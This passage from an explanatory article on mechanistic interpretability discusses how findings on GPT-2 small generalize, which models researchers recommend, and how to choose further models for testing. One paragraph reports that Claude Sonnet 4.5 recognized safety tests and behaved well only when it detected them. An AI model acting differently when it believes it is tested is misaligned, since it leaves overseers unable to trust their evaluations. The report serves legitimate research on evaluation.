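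The available models aren't a random sample of possible designs because, as Trott points out, developers release models for particular research or commercial reasons. A researcher interested in the models that people use most may do better to test those models directly than to estimate how often findings fail to carry over from one model to another.

Knowing what a mechanism depends on can also justify a generalization, however few models have been tested. Entropy neurons depend only on parts that nearly all current language models have, which gives us a reason to expect them in an untested model. A claim about head 9.9 has no comparable support. The number of models tested matters most when nobody knows why a finding holds.

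### Which models researchers now recommend

In their 2025 review of open problems, Sharkey and colleagues say that most mechanistic research covers only convolutional image models and language models based on BERT or GPT. They consider it an open question whether the conclusions hold in other models, though they note that some methods do transfer. Their description of the field is general, whereas the review of syntax research mentioned earlier counted published work.

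Google DeepMind's team goes further and advises against using GPT-2 small as a default. It recommends starting in a "robustly useful setting", meaning one that resembles important aspects of future systems, which excludes toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 small. The team argues that these are so far from the most advanced models that researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that won't generalize. It accepts that some projects on such models can be great, but expects researchers to make a more convincing case for what those projects will contribute.

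Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognize safety tests, a problem that couldn't have arisen in GPT-2 small, which has no comparable awareness. Anthropic found that Claude no longer misbehaved at all in the company's existing safety tests, apparently because it had become better at recognizing them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with being tested, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses the same case to argue that simple steering can work better than more complex methods.

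Newcomers are now often advised to use different models for learning and for research. One guide, updated in September 2025, has beginners practise techniques such as activation patching on GPT-2 small. It suggests Qwen3 as a default model family, partly because Qwen3 comes in many sizes and each model can answer with or without written reasoning. Such advice goes out of date quickly, and by 2026 Nanda's group was already testing the Jacobian lens on Qwen 3.6.

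Trott suggests Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published far more about how the models were made than most companies do. Pythia is older and weaker than Qwen3, but researchers can compare versions of it that differ in random seed, size or stage of training. In a study of why models differ, controlling these factors may matter more than using a recent model.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) focus on how researchers word their claims. They want each study to specify the quantity it measures, the interventions it uses and the alternative explanations that its evidence can't exclude. Finding a circuit by ablation, for instance, supports the claim that removing its parts changes the model's behaviour on the tested prompts, but not that the circuit is the only possible explanation or that it works on other prompts. Wording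 the claim this precisely lets another team see what it would have to reproduce in a second model.

### Choosing a second and a third model

A good second model for testing a claim about GPT-2 is different enough that the claim could fail, but similar enough that researchers could explain the failure. Pythia 160M is a strong candidate for GPT-2 small. It has the same number of layers and heads and is nearly the same size, but it has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, represents position differently and was trained on different text. Retrained copies of GPT-2 are still worth testing first, as a baseline.

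The third model should come from a current family and lack the GPT-2 feature that the claim seems to depend on. For example, a Qwen or Llama model is the obvious test of a claim that duplicate-token heads copy locations from GPT-2's position vectors. For a new version of the logit lens, GPT-Neo 125M and BLOOM 560M are also worth including, despite their age, because the original lens is known to fail on them.

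Suppose the second and third models are Pythia 160M and Qwen3 1.7B. The four possible results suggest different next steps.

| Pythia 160M | Qwen3 1.7B | What to investigate next |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Larger models and more families |
| Holds | Fails | Size, shared keys and values, or newer training methods |
| Fails | Holds | Something unusual about Pythia, or a mistake in the experiment |
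| Fails | Fails | A peculiarity of GPT-2, or a method that works only there |

Before testing for the mechanism in other models, researchers should check that each model can do the task. They also need prompts that suit each model's tokenizer. If the method might fail, a second method that makes different assumptions can help distinguish a missing mechanism from one the first method can't detect.

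Two successes would still leave the statistical bound at 78%, so the choice of models matters more than their number. A model in which the claim could easily fail is a better test than several close relatives of GPT-2. Researchers should also decide in advance what would count as failure. Otherwise, they could describe any head that attends to a name as a name mover, and the claim would seem to hold in almost every model they tried.
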